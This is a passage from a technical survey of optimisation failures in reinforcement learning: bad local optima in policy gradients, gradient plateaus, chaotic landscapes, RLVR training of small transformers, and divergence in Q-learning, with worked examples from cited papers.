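| 2 | $5.4 + 1.13\theta - 5.33\theta^2$ | At 0 from starts below 0.106, otherwise at 1 |
| 3 | $5.4 - 1.05\theta - 3.15\theta^2$ | At 1 from every start |
| Very large | $5.4 - 4.2\theta$ | At 1 from every start |

The costs at the two ends stay the same, because a policy that never varies is unaffected by how often the learner redraws it. Only the costs in between change, and by $k = 3$ the cost decreases all the way from one end to the other.

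For the general case, DeWeese and Qu proved a bound on every stationary point and local minimum of the $k$-step objective. If the learner draws a deterministic policy from the probabilities at such a point, its expected cost exceeds that of the best deterministic policy in the family by at most

$$\frac{8\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\, g_{\max},$$

where $g_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost of one step. After $T$ updates of gradient descent, the bound has an extra term that shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. It does not contain the mismatch coefficient $D$, so it holds even when training never starts in some of the states that matter.

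The bound is loose, though. In the two-state problem it equals $80 \times 0.8^k$, which is 41 at $k=3$, although no policy drawn there can be more than 4.2 worse than the best. The bound isn't useful until $k=14$, when it first falls below 4.2. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $k$ must be about 440 to bring the bound below a tenth of the largest possible total cost.

The assumptions matter more than the constant. The learner must be able to put any probability on any deterministic policy in the family, and the basic version of the theorem gives each one its own weight. With ten observations and four actions for each, there are already $4^{10}$, or about a million, deterministic policies. The $1/T$ rate is measured in updates and does not include the computation each update takes. The analysis also assumes exact gradients and a smooth objective. When the environment is random, estimating $Q^k$ takes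 repeated simulation, and as $k$ grows the method gets closer to evaluating every policy in full. The benchmark is the best *deterministic* policy, and an agent that cannot see the whole state may do better by acting randomly.

DeWeese and Qu tried the method only on the two-state problem and four other small, made-up ones. One of the four shows the effect of poor coverage on a policy that can tell every state apart and choose its action freely in each. The agent starts in the middle of a row of seven squares. The leftmost square gives a reward of 1 per step, the rightmost gives 20, and the two squares before the rightmost each give a penalty of 3. Always going left is worth 7.29 and always going right is worth 140.67, yet the always-left policy is a stationary point. Under that policy the agent never reaches the squares on the right, so it learns nothing about what to do there, and a single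 step towards them only brings a penalty. The gradient first points towards the better policy at $k = 6$.

### Actions that share parameters

Bad local optima do not need a sequence of decisions. Suppose the agent makes one choice, and each action $a$ has a known reward $r(a)$ and a list of features $\phi(a)$. A linear softmax policy uses one set of parameters $\theta$ for all the actions:

$$\pi_\theta(a) = \frac{e^{\langle\theta,\phi(a)\rangle}}{\sum_{b} e^{\langle\theta,\phi(b)\rangle}}, \qquad J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a).$$

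Mei and colleagues proved that gradient ascent finds the best action when every action has its own score, but it may not when actions share parameters. For example, suppose three actions have features −1, 0.9 and 1 and rewards 1, 0 and 1.5, and each action's score is its feature times a shared parameter $\theta$. A large positive $\theta$ makes the policy choose the third action, which is the best. But raising $\theta$ also makes the second action more likely, because its feature is almost the same, and that action earns no reward.

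At $\theta = 0$ all three actions are equally likely and the expected reward is 0.83. The slope is −0.083, so gradient ascent lowers $\theta$ and drifts towards the first action, with a reward of 1. To end at the best action, training has to start above roughly $\theta = 0.84$, where the policy already chooses it 47% of the time. (Neither action is quite a local optimum in the strict sense, because the policy approaches it only as $\theta$ goes to infinity.)

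The number of suboptimal local optima can grow very quickly with the number of actions and features. In *Surrogate Objectives for Batch Policy Optimization in One-step Decision Making*, Chen, Gummadi and colleagues (2019) proved that the expected reward of a one-step decision can have exponentially many local optima in the worst case, even if the learner knows the reward of every action. This result is about expected reward in one-step decisions, though people sometimes cite it as a fact about reinforcement learning in general.

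Lazić, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration*, connect the theorem to longer tasks. Algorithms such as trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO, improve a policy in rounds. Each round maximises the new policy's expected advantage while holding fixed the visited states and the estimated advantage of each action, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average. For a single observation, this objective has the same form as the one-step objective above, so the number of local optima within one round can grow exponentially with the number of actions and features. The paper attributes the difficulty to policies with too few parameters. The theorem does not count the local optima of the full return of a large neural network over many steps.

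The same problem affects learning from recorded choices. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) applies the theorem to methods that reweight each recorded reward by how likely the new policy is to repeat the recorded action. For the same policies, a weighted log-likelihood objective is concave, so it has no bad local optima. Chen, Gummadi and colleagues also offer a convex substitute for the expected reward. Some bad local optima therefore come from the choice of objective, and a different objective for the same task can remove them.

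### Agents that choose separately

Several agents with a common goal can get stuck because each adjusts its own policy while the others stay as they are. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, a study of multi-agent reinforcement learning, give an example with two agents who each choose $a$ or $b$. They earn 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and nothing if they differ. If they choose $a$ with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected reward is

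$$J(p,q) = 2pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 - p - q + 3pq.$$

The slope in $p$ is $3q-1$, so if the second agent chooses $a$ less than a third of the time, the first agent does better by choosing it less often. The same is true with the agents swapped. At $(0,0)$ both always choose $b$ and earn 1. Neither can gain by changing alone, although both would earn more if they switched to $a$ together.

Gradient ascent on the two probabilities with small steps ends at $(0,0)$ whenever $p+q$ starts below 2/3. If every starting pair is equally likely, that happens in 2/9 of runs, or about 22%. A larger reward for choosing $a$ together makes this outcome less likely but still possible. With a reward of 100 instead of 2, runs would still end at $(0,0)$ whenever $p+q$ starts below 2/101.

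A single controller choosing for both agents doesn't have this difficulty. It assigns a probability $x$ to each of the four pairs of actions, so its expected reward, $2x_{aa} + x_{bb}$, is linear in these probabilities. It can move probability directly from "both $b$" to "both $a$", whereas separate agents can only get there through policies under which their actions often mismatch. The two-state problem has the same structure over time, because one right move pays off only if the others follow, and each move is sampled separately.

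Zhang, Shi and colleagues show that a strong enough entropy bonus can remove the suboptimal local optimum. In the two-agent problem, the bonus adds $\iota$ times the entropy of each agent's choice to the objective. The curvature of $J$ is at most 3 in any direction, and that of the entropy term is at most $-4\iota$, so the total is concave once $\iota$ exceeds 0.75. With $\iota = 0.8$ there is a single optimum, at which each agent chooses $a$ about 89% of the time. Together they earn 1.59 on average, which is more than 1 but well short of 2. Zhang, Shi and colleagues describe the bonus as a remedy but not a universal fix, because their guarantee requires it to be strong.

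### What gradient methods guarantee in general

For an arbitrary smooth family of policies, the proven guarantees are much weaker than convergence to a global optimum. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies*, proved that a policy-gradient method with noisy but unbiased gradients converges to the set of stationary points. They assume bounded rewards, a policy whose log-probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. Getting the expected squared length of the gradient below $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates. They add that some earlier papers claimed convergence to local optima from any starting point, although the theory those papers relied on supported this only for starting points near a local optimum.

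The distinction matters because a stationary point can be the worst policy available. Zhang, Shi and colleagues give an example in which a machine has three states, L, M and R, and earns 1 per step in L and R but nothing in M. The controller cannot see the state, and chooses action $\ell$ with probability $p$ and action $r$ otherwise. Action $\ell$ keeps the machine in L, moves it from M to L, and moves it from R to M. Action $r$ does the same with L and R swapped. Always choosing the same action therefore soon earns 1 on every step.

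At $p = 1/2$ the machine spends a third of its time in each state. Choosing $\ell$ helps in L exactly as much as it hurts in R, so the gradient is zero. The average reward is 2/3, the lowest for any $p$, while $p = 1/4$ gives 10/13. Better estimates of the values would not help, because the controller cannot act differently in L and R.

A small push in either direction is enough to get away from this point, since the reward curves upwards on both sides. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues designed a method that supplies such pushes. Every so many updates it takes a larger step than usual, which magnifies the noise in the gradient along the directions in which the objective curves upwards most. They prove that it reaches, with high probability, a point where

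$$\|\nabla J(\theta)\| \le \epsilon_g \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_{\max}\!\left[\nabla^2 J(\theta)\right] \le \epsilon_h.$$

The first condition is that the slope is nearly zero. The second puts an upper bound on $\lambda_{\max}$, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, so the objective curves upwards at most slightly in any direction. If every saddle point has a direction of definite upward curvature, points that satisfy both conditions exactly are local optima. The method also requires rewards that are all positive or all negative, and a policy in which every parameter has some effect on behaviour.

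This guarantee applies equally to good and bad local optima. In the two-agent problem, noise will dislodge a run that reaches the saddle point at $p = q = 1/3$, but the same noise determines whether the run goes on to earn 1 or 2. In the two-state problem, the always-left policy is a local optimum, so the method can stop there and still satisfy the guarantee.

### How common they are

These examples and theorems show that bad local optima can exist, but not how often training ends in one. That depends on the sizes of the basins of attraction and on where runs begin. A problem could have a million bad local optima that almost no run reaches, or a single one where nearly every run ends.

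Practitioners usually start from a policy that is close to random, which means $\theta = 0.5$ in the two-state problem and $p = q = 0.5$ in the two-agent problem. Both starts lead to the best policy. In the three-action example, however, a random start leads to the wrong action.

Some of the published examples also depend on careful tuning. In one of DeWeese and Qu's problems, two agents each hold the number 0 or 1. They earn more for matching on 1 than on 0, but lose reward when they switch. The policy "always choose 0" earns 24.2, while the best policy earns 95.8. It is a stationary point because none of the 15 alternatives gives a first-order improvement. The closest alternative, in which both agents keep whatever number they have, falls short by only 0.017. If all four starting states were equally likely, this alternative would be an improvement, and "always choose 0" would no longer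 be stationary.

In another of DeWeese and Qu's problems, two agents on either side of a wall can press a nearby pair of buttons that gives a reward of 5 per step or a distant pair that gives 18, and leaving a pair carries a penalty of 30. Each agent sees the other only when both are at the nearby pair. Settling at the nearby buttons is a stationary point even when all nine starting states are equally likely, and it has a value of 41.7, compared with 152.2 for the best policy. DeWeese and Qu checked all 576 deterministic joint policies and found no first-order improvement. Both results concern the slope at one chosen policy and don't measure how many training runs would end there.

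Zhang, Koppel and colleagues remark, as background and without measuring it, that local optima usually perform reasonably well, and sometimes about as well as the global one. The small examples show that local optima can perform badly, but they were constructed to show this. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes the optimisation properties of the objective as "not well understood" even for linear softmax policies with a single decision.

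Lazić and colleagues come closest to an experiment on the question. They trained policies to balance a pole on a moving cart, with five runs for each method. One method maximised the expected advantage and stopped each round when the new policy had moved a set distance from the old one. With linear softmax policies, it oscillated more than methods that penalised the distance instead. With a small neural network in place of the linear policy, it tended to perform better. They suggest that the larger policy may have had an easier optimisation landscape, which would fit the theory that too few parameters create suboptimal local optima.

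But the same paper contains another explanation for the oscillation. Lazić and colleagues proved that TRPO, with a fixed distance limit, never settles on a problem with two actions, noisy rewards and no bad local optima. Whenever an unlucky batch of data makes the worse action look better, the update moves the policy towards it as far as the limit allows. With a limit of 0.1, the probability of the best action then falls to about 0.9 or lower, however good the policy was before.

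Lazić and colleagues also tested two harder tasks, swinging the pole up from below and catching a ball in a cup. All the methods needed longer rounds on these tasks to find any reward by chance, and the researchers could not separate the effects of the landscape from those of poor exploration.

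## Flat and rough regions that stall training without a local optimum

Lazić and colleagues could not tell whether their slow runs were stuck or just finding too little reward. Most flat training curves are ambiguous in this way. A run can stop improving without being at a local optimum, either because its gradient is too small to have a visible effect or because the objective is so jagged that the gradient is useless.

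### Policies that hardly vary

Take a softmax policy with a single decision, where action $a$ has reward $r(a)$ and score $\theta(a)$. The slope of the expected reward in each score is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta(a)} = \pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - J\big).$$

Gradient ascent barely raises the probability of an action that the policy almost never takes, however good the action is. Suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 0, and the policy takes the better one with probability $p$. The slope is $p(1-p)$, which is tiny when $p$ is near 0. The table shows how long exact gradient ascent with a step size of 0.4 takes to raise $p$ to one half.

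| Starting $p$ | Updates needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | About 140 |
| 0.001 | About 1,300 |
| 0.000001 | About 1.25 million |

The expected reward rises all the way, so there is no local optimum. Sampling makes the stall look even more like one. At $p = 0.001$, a batch of 100 episodes has a 90% chance of containing no reward, in which case REINFORCE's gradient estimate is exactly zero.

Having many actions can also stall training. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* proves that on some one-decision problems, softmax gradient ascent stays at least 0.9 below the best value for a number of steps proportional to the number of actions.

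More generally, the policy gradient is the covariance between the reward and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, so it is small whenever the reward barely varies across the policy's samples. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) treats near-determinism as a special case and notes that language models are rarely so deterministic. But a language model that cannot solve a problem may write a hundred different wrong answers, all of which score 0. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) considers rewards that come from a second model trained on human preferences. If that model gives similar scores to everything the policy writes, the objective is flat there too. Someone who tampered with the reward model could therefore slow training without changing which policy is best, although many training programs rescale rewards, which would undo part of the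 effect.

### A chain on which delays compound

Softmax gradient ascent always reaches the best tabular policy in the end, if training starts in every state. Li and colleagues constructed problems on which this takes at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates, where $|S|$ is the number of states, $\eta$ is the step size, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. That is how long it takes to bring the average gap to the best policy down to 0.07, with rewards between −1 and 1. The learner has every advantage: exact gradients, a uniform starting policy, episodes that start equally often in every state, and at most three actions to choose from.

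The states that matter form a chain. In each one the agent can stop and collect a reward of about 0.5, or move one place down the chain for no immediate reward. An agent that keeps moving collects about 1 at the bottom, so moving is always best. But moving has a higher expected return than stopping only if the policy has already learned to keep moving in the states below. Until then, training lowers the probability of moving. By the time the policy has learned to move in the lower states, that probability is tiny, and so is the gradient that would raise it.

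A third action, which also pays about 0.5 and has a small chance of moving two places down, makes matters worse. Once the lower states improve, this action becomes slightly better than stopping, so the policy switches to it first and only later learns to move.

Each state's learning time is at least roughly that of the state two places below it, raised to the power of 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places above it take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

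These are worst cases with very many states. The theorem requires $\gamma$ above 0.96 and a number of states at least proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{-6}$, which already exceeds a billion at $\gamma = 0.97$. The delay also depends on the update rule as much as on the problem. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the natural policy gradient with exact Q-values reaches the same accuracy in fewer than 600,000 updates, regardless of the number of states.

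### Getting out of a corner

*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) studies policies near a "corner", where one wrong action has nearly all the probability. It returns to the problem with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, where ordinary softmax gradient ascent needs over 7,000 updates to escape the corner.

The delay comes partly from the worst action. As long as the policy sometimes takes it, the average reward stays below 0.9, so the second-best action is better than average. Because the policy also takes the second-best action more often than the best one, the second-best action's score rises faster.

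Their remedy is the update rule from Osband's *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026). It multiplies each action's term in the gradient by a weight

$$w(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-A(a)\,\ell(a)/\kappa}}, \qquad \ell(a) = -\log \pi(a),$$

where $A(a)$ is the action's advantage and $\kappa$ is a constant. A rare action that does well gets a weight near 1, a rare action that does badly gets a weight near 0, and common actions get about one half. The result is no longer the gradient of the expected reward, and *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) describes it as "deliberately biased".

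In the limit of small $\kappa$, the rule drops every action that is worse than average. For a policy that starts near the corner of action $j$, and gives the best action at least a $1/K$ share of the remaining probability, Mei and Osband bound the escape time by

$$\frac{4K}{\Delta\,\varepsilon_0}\,\log\frac{\pi_0(j)}{\pi_0(a^*)}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of actions, $\Delta$ is the difference in reward between the best action $a^*$ and $j$, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the total probability that the starting policy $\pi_0$ assigns to actions other than $j$. Time is measured until $a^*$ becomes as likely as $j$ or the policy leaves the area near the corner.

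Mei and Osband call this bound logarithmic, and it is logarithmic in the ratio of probabilities. But $\varepsilon_0$ is in the denominator, so a policy that starts deeper in the corner can still take much longer. In the two-action problem, the new rule is no faster than the old one, because there is no third action to slow the policy down.

The new rule helped in their experiments. They trained a network to classify handwritten digits by trial and error, after first training it to give the same wrong digit for every image. With ordinary policy gradient, the error after 10,000 steps of recovery was higher the longer the bad pretraining had lasted. With the new rule, it hardly depended on the pretraining, over 100 runs for each setting.

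The new rule can also stall where the ordinary gradient does not. In Mei and Osband's counterexample, one parameter sets the probability $p$ of taking an action in two equally likely states. The action's reward is 10 in one state and −100 in the other, so the expected reward is $-45p$ and the best policy never takes the action. Ordinary gradient ascent drives $p$ to 0. The limiting form of the new rule gives too little weight to the large loss and settles at $p = 1/11$, where the expected reward is about −4.1.

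### What an entropy bonus does to the objective

With a single decision and an entropy bonus of weight $\tau$, the policy that maximizes the modified objective takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{r(a)/\tau}$. For rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and $\tau = 0.1$, this policy takes the best action only 73% of the time and gets an average reward of 0.97. With $\tau = 0.01$, it takes the best action more than 99.99% of the time.

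The faster convergence that Mei and colleagues proved depends on the policies training passes through. The bonus does little for a policy that is already in a corner, because the slope is still proportional to the action's probability. In the two-action problem, at $p = 0.001$, a bonus of $\tau = 0.1$ makes the slope only 1.7 times as steep.

The bonus helps mainly by keeping the policy out of corners. Consider a policy that starts at $p = 0.5$ and an attacker who swaps the two rewards for a while and then stops. Without a bonus, $p$ keeps falling during the attack, and getting back to 0.5 takes about as many updates as the attack lasted. With $\tau = 0.2$, $p$ never falls below 0.0067, and recovery takes fewer than 200 updates at a step size of 0.4, however long the attack lasted. The drawback is that the final policy takes the right action 99.3% of the time instead of always.

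It is less clear how well entropy regularisation works for language models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* notes that it often brings no noticeable improvement in text generation, because there are so many possible outputs.

### Objectives without a usable gradient

In some problems the gradient fails because the objective is too rough. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) studies control problems with continuous states, such as swinging a robot arm. In a chaotic system, two trajectories that start very close together separate at a rate of about $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent. Discounting weights step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. If $\lambda$ is greater than $-\log\gamma$, the separation grows faster than the discount weight shrinks, until the trajectories are as far apart as the system allows.

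For a deterministic policy in such a system, they proved that

$$|J(\theta') - J(\theta)| \le C\,\|\theta' - \theta\|^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{-\log \gamma}{\lambda}.$$

The number $\alpha$ is a Hölder exponent. An exponent of 1 limits the objective's slope. With an exponent below 1, the objective may be infinitely steep, in which case it has no gradient.

In their simplest example, the state is a number between −1 and 1. The policy multiplies it by $\theta$ at every step, and the result is clipped to that range. The penalty at each step is the state's distance from zero. With $\theta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the exponent is $0.105/0.693$, or about 0.15. An agent that starts exactly at zero stays there and receives no penalty, but even the smallest displacement doubles at every step until the state reaches −1 or 1.

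| Starting state | Total cost | Cost divided by displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.93 | 3,930 |
| 0.000001 | 1.38 | 1.4 million |
| 0.000000001 | 0.48 | 480 million |

Making the displacement a thousand times smaller only cuts the cost to about a third, so the slope at zero is infinite. This table shows the effect of changing the starting state, but changing a policy parameter can have the same effect. In another of their examples, the policy adds a small random push of between $b$ and $2b$ at each step. With the same $\theta$ and $\gamma$, raising $b$ from zero to one millionth increases the total cost by at least 1.1, and no value of $b$ can increase it by more than 9.

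Both examples are rough only at a single point. Wang and colleagues use the logistic map, $s_{t+1} = \theta s_t(1-s_t)$, a standard example of chaos, to show an objective that is jagged over a whole range. They plotted the objective for $\theta$ between 3.3 and 3.9, and it became rougher as $\gamma$ increased. But chaos doesn't guarantee roughness. If every step has the same reward, the objective is smooth whatever the system does.

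To measure roughness in simulated robots, they sampled random parameters around a given policy and checked how quickly the spread of returns shrank as the parameters got closer together. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the exponent was about 0.99 for a single pendulum, which is practically smooth, and 0.43 for the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum. These measurements used randomly chosen network weights, so they do not show how often a training run enters rough regions.

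The result does not apply when an episode has a fixed number of steps and the dynamics are differentiable, or when there are finitely many states, because the objective is then smooth. This kind of roughness therefore does not affect a language model that writes a limited number of tokens. But a smooth objective can still be unusable. In the doubling example, the slope just above zero is 445 if the episode lasts 10 steps and about $4 \times 10^{25}$ if it lasts 100, and it holds only over a tiny distance.

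Policy gradient methods still often work on chaotic systems. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) attributes this to the randomness in the policy's actions, which averages the objective over nearby actions and smooths out its fine detail. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) adopts the same explanation.

But the noise also changes the objective. Suppose the return has two bell-shaped bumps far apart: a narrow peak of height 1 and width 0.1, and a broad hill of height 0.6 and width 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 lowers the peak to 0.32 but the hill only to 0.57, so training now favors the hill. Wang and colleagues found this problem with quadrotors, where the good policies form a narrow peak. On a task where a one-legged robot has to stand up, training failed with either too little or too much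 noise.

### A reasoning task without traps

Practitioners who train language models with RLVR often say that a run is "trapped in a local optimum". Rubin and Ringel (2026) tested this claim in *RLVR Landscapes for Iterated Multiplications Can Be Benign*, using tasks small enough to analyse exactly.

The policy reads a sequence of $T$ symbols and must multiply them in order, using a fixed multiplication table. Each symbol appears exactly once in every row and column of the table. The policy writes one token after each symbol and earns a reward of 1 if the last token is the correct product, and 0 otherwise. The simplest case is parity, where the symbols are bits and the answer is whether the number of ones is odd. The other cases use five symbols, with either addition modulo 5 or an irregular table.

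In the basic version, the policy observes only the current symbol, its own previous token and the position in the sequence. It has to learn to use its tokens as memory. The policy is a table with a separate row for each combination of these inputs. Since it cannot observe the running product, the usual guarantee for tabular policies does not apply.

Rubin and Ringel call a deterministic policy of this kind a code. They treat each cell as a "spin" in a spin glass, a physical model of a disordered magnet, and the negative of the reward as the energy. Because an episode visits each cell at most once, the entropy-regularised objective then satisfies

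$$J(\pi) + \tau \sum_c H(\pi_c) \;\le\; \tau \log \sum_m e^{J(m)/\tau},$$

where $H(\pi_c)$ is the entropy of the choice in cell $c$ and $m$ runs over all codes. The right-hand side is a quantity that physicists know how to study, and it limits what any training method can achieve. The same picture suggests a way to search for good codes. A Monte Carlo search changes one cell at a time at random and, in its simplest form, keeps any change that does not lower the reward.

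For the basic version with independent, uniformly random symbols, they proved that such changes can lead from any code to a perfect one. For example, in the parity of two bits, a code that always writes 0 first and then copies the second bit is right half the time. It never writes 1 first, so it never uses the cells for "my previous token was 1", and changing them doesn't affect its accuracy. The search can set those cells to write the opposite of the second bit. It can then make the policy write 1 first whenever the first bit is 1, which makes the code perfect. The general proof repeats this step. Whenever two different running products share a token, some other token must be unused, and the search can set that token's cells in advance without affecting accuracy.

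Rubin and Ringel describe this as having no suboptimal local maxima. More exactly, the theorem rules out traps, meaning suboptimal policies that cannot be improved even after a series of changes that leave the return the same. A policy in a flat region may still be a local optimum in the broad sense that no nearby policy is better, as in the example where the wrong first action gives a reward of 0.5. Gradient methods cannot make the changes that prepare for an improvement without altering the return, because the gradient is exactly zero in a cell that the policy never uses.

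For parity at $T = 10$, Rubin and Ringel also counted about 275 billion codes, 99.3% of which score exactly 0.5, the same as guessing. The reward has the form $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mu_1\mu_2\cdots\mu_T$, where $\mu_t$ lies between −1 and 1 and measures how reliable step $t$ is. If every $\mu_t$ is 0.5, the policy is right 50.05% of the time. A learner would need about a million episodes just to reduce the sampling error to the size of the policy's advantage over guessing.

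### Exact updates that stop short

Training can also fail when the updates are exact rather than sampled. Rubin and Ringel also trained these policies with exact updates, which repeatedly move a random 30% of the cells part of the way to their best values given all the others. They compared this with Monte Carlo search on seven versions of the task, some of which let the policy see more of the input. The search found a perfect code in all 268 runs. The exact updates found one in all 100 runs on parity, but in only 40 of the other 168.

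Rubin and Ringel think the difference comes from how the two methods handle ties. The search picks one of several equally good tokens at random, so it keeps moving across a flat region until it finds an improvement. The exact updates split the probability evenly between the tied tokens, after which the probabilities stop changing.

They tried two remedies: strengthening the entropy bonus, and resetting 2% of the cells to random values every ten iterations for a while.

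| Task | Perfect runs, plain | Best entropy bonus | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 5, $T=8$ | 17 of 60 | No gain | 59 of 60 |
| Irregular table, $T=8$ | 23 of 60 | Slight gain | 60 of 60 |
| Irregular table, wider view, three sets of lengths | 0 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Irregular table, three symbols ahead, $T=7$ | 0 of 12 | No gain | 0 of 12 |

Even in the last case, resets raised the average reward from 0.76 to 0.94. On the tasks where the entropy bonus helped most, most of the benefit came within a narrow range of $\tau$, and values a few times larger were too high. The spin model of parity has a sharp threshold, at $\tau = 1/(6T\ln 2)$ for long sequences. Above it, the useless codes dominate because they are so numerous, and the average reward drops from 1 to 0.5.

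### Changes that create traps

The theorem depends on each cell being used at only one step. If the policy cannot see its position in the sequence, it has to use the same cell at several steps, and a change that helps at one step can do harm at another. Rubin and Ringel call such policies tied. On the irregular table with $T = 7$, all 12 Monte Carlo runs with a tied policy stopped short of a perfect code, at rewards between 0.83 and 0.98. An exhaustive search confirmed that at least ten of them were in real traps.

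Correlated inputs also create traps. Rubin and Ringel used a parity task whose bits tended to repeat, and checked every possible code for sequences of up to eight bits. At eight bits, only 2,432 of about 35 million local maxima were traps, yet about one search in eight ended in one. All the traps were shortcuts that ignore one or two bits and are still right 90% or 82% of the time.

### From tables to transformers

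Rubin and Ringel then tested a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, with about 790,000 parameters. They took sequences of codes from successful Monte Carlo searches and trained the network to imitate each code in turn. Moving its weights in a straight line from one code to the next caused no loss of reward in 159 of 180 steps, and the largest loss was 0.002. So the network can follow the same escape routes, at least when it is trained to imitate each step.

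Finding a route by reinforcement learning was much harder. The transformer trained from scratch, starting with very short sequences and moving to longer ones as it improved. Earlier attempts with other algorithms, batch sizes and forms of exploration had all failed at length 4. With an entropy coefficient of 0.1 or less, no run beat chance at length 8. At a coefficient of 0.3, five of eight runs on addition modulo 5 and three of eight on the irregular table exceeded 95% accuracy at that length. Some went on to sequences of 18 or 20 symbols.

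Before Rubin and Ringel raised the coefficient that far, these runs would have looked like clear cases of a bad local optimum. But the best coefficient varied by task. With a coefficient of 1, all five runs solved addition modulo 5 and two of five solved parity, while accuracy on the irregular table fell to 22%, close to guessing. These bonuses are 10 to 100 times larger than usual, and Rubin and Ringel expect that they would damage a pretrained language model.

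## Value-based learning: several stable outcomes, or none

Q-learning can also end at a poor policy or never settle on one. "Local minimum" is often the wrong term for these failures, because the usual Q-learning update does not descend a fixed function.

### A target that moves with the estimate

Suppose a learner with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. It then makes the update

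$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(y - Q_\theta(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a), \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_\theta(s',a').$$

This update is gradient descent on the squared error if the target $y$ is constant. With bootstrapping, $y$ changes with $\theta$, and the update does not account for that change.

Choosing a different loss function does not solve the problem. In a true gradient, parameter 1 affects the slope in parameter 2 exactly as much as parameter 2 affects the slope in parameter 1. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, and the episode then ends. If the learner keeps separate values $q_1$ and $q_2$, the average updates are proportional to $r_1 + \gamma q_2 - q_1$ and $r_2 - q_2$. Raising $q_2$ changes the first update, but raising $q_1$ does not change the second, so these updates are not the gradient of any function. Xu and Gu (2019) similarly note in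 *A Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Learning with Neural Network Function Approximation* that, with neural networks, the update is not the gradient of the error they want to minimise, even on average.

A learner can instead use gradient descent on the squared Bellman error, the average squared gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation. This is a true loss function and can have local minima. In a random environment, however, computing its gradient requires averaging over the possible next states, and a single observed step shows only one of them.

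DQN is a partial exception. It computes its targets from a separate copy of the network, called the target network, which it refreshes only occasionally. As *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (2026) explains, training between two refreshes is an ordinary supervised learning problem. The network could get stuck in a local minimum of that problem, but the next refresh changes the loss.

### Convergence with a table, divergence without one

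The moving target does no harm when the learner has a separate entry for every state and action. Write $\mathcal{T}Q$ for the table that results from replacing every entry of $Q$ with its average target. For any two tables,

$$\max_{s,a}|\mathcal{T}Q - \mathcal{T}Q'| \;\le\; \gamma \max_{s,a}|Q - Q'|.$$

Each round of updates brings any two tables closer together, so only one table, $Q^*$, can stay unchanged. Learning from samples also converges to $Q^*$ from any starting point, given enough exploration and suitably shrinking step sizes. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) gives the exact condition on the step sizes: their sum must be infinite, and the sum of their squares must be finite.

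After computing the targets, a learner with fewer parameters than table entries must look for the closest function it can represent. This second step can increase the distance between two estimates by more than the first step reduced it. The fixed points of the combined update solve the projected Bellman equation, $Q = \mathrm{Proj}(\mathcal{T}Q)$, which may have one solution, several or none.

The learner may move away from a solution even when one exists. *Multi-Bellman operator for convergence of Q-learning with linear function approximation* (Carvalho, Santos and Melo, 2023) reproduces a classic example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. It has two states and one action, which always leads to the second state. The learner estimates the values of the two states as $\omega$ and $2\omega$, where $\omega$ is its only parameter. Every reward is zero, so the correct answer is $\omega = 0$.

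With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is $0.9 \times 2\omega = 1.8\omega$ from either state. In the first state the estimate is $0.8\omega$ too low, so the update raises $\omega$ by $0.8\omega$ times the step size. In the second state the estimate is $0.2\omega$ too high. Because that estimate is $2\omega$, its gradient is 2, and the update lowers $\omega$ by $0.4\omega$ times the step size. If the learner samples both states equally often, $\omega$ grows by an average of $0.2\omega$ times the step size per update. At a step size of 0.01, $\omega$ doubles about every 350 updates, without limit.

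Leemon Baird's 1995 example, the best-known case of divergence, has the same flaw on a larger scale. The version that Carvalho and colleagues use has six states and again no rewards. One action always leads to the sixth state, and the other leads to one of the first five at random. The correct values are all zero, and the learner can represent them exactly with its 13 weights. But one weight contributes to the value of the first action in every state, and it counts double in the sixth, where that action leads.

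Divergence of this kind takes three ingredients, which researchers call the deadly triad:

- function approximation, so that changing one value changes others;
- bootstrapping;
- off-policy training, meaning that the data do not come from the policy whose values the learner is estimating.

Removing function approximation, bootstrapping or off-policy training stops $\omega$ from growing in the two-state example. If the learner stores a separate value for each state, a table replaces the function approximation. If it trains on observed returns, which are all zero, $\omega$ shrinks. With off-policy training, $\omega$ grows only if more than a third of the samples come from the first state, but an agent that followed the policy would move to the second state on its first step and stay there.

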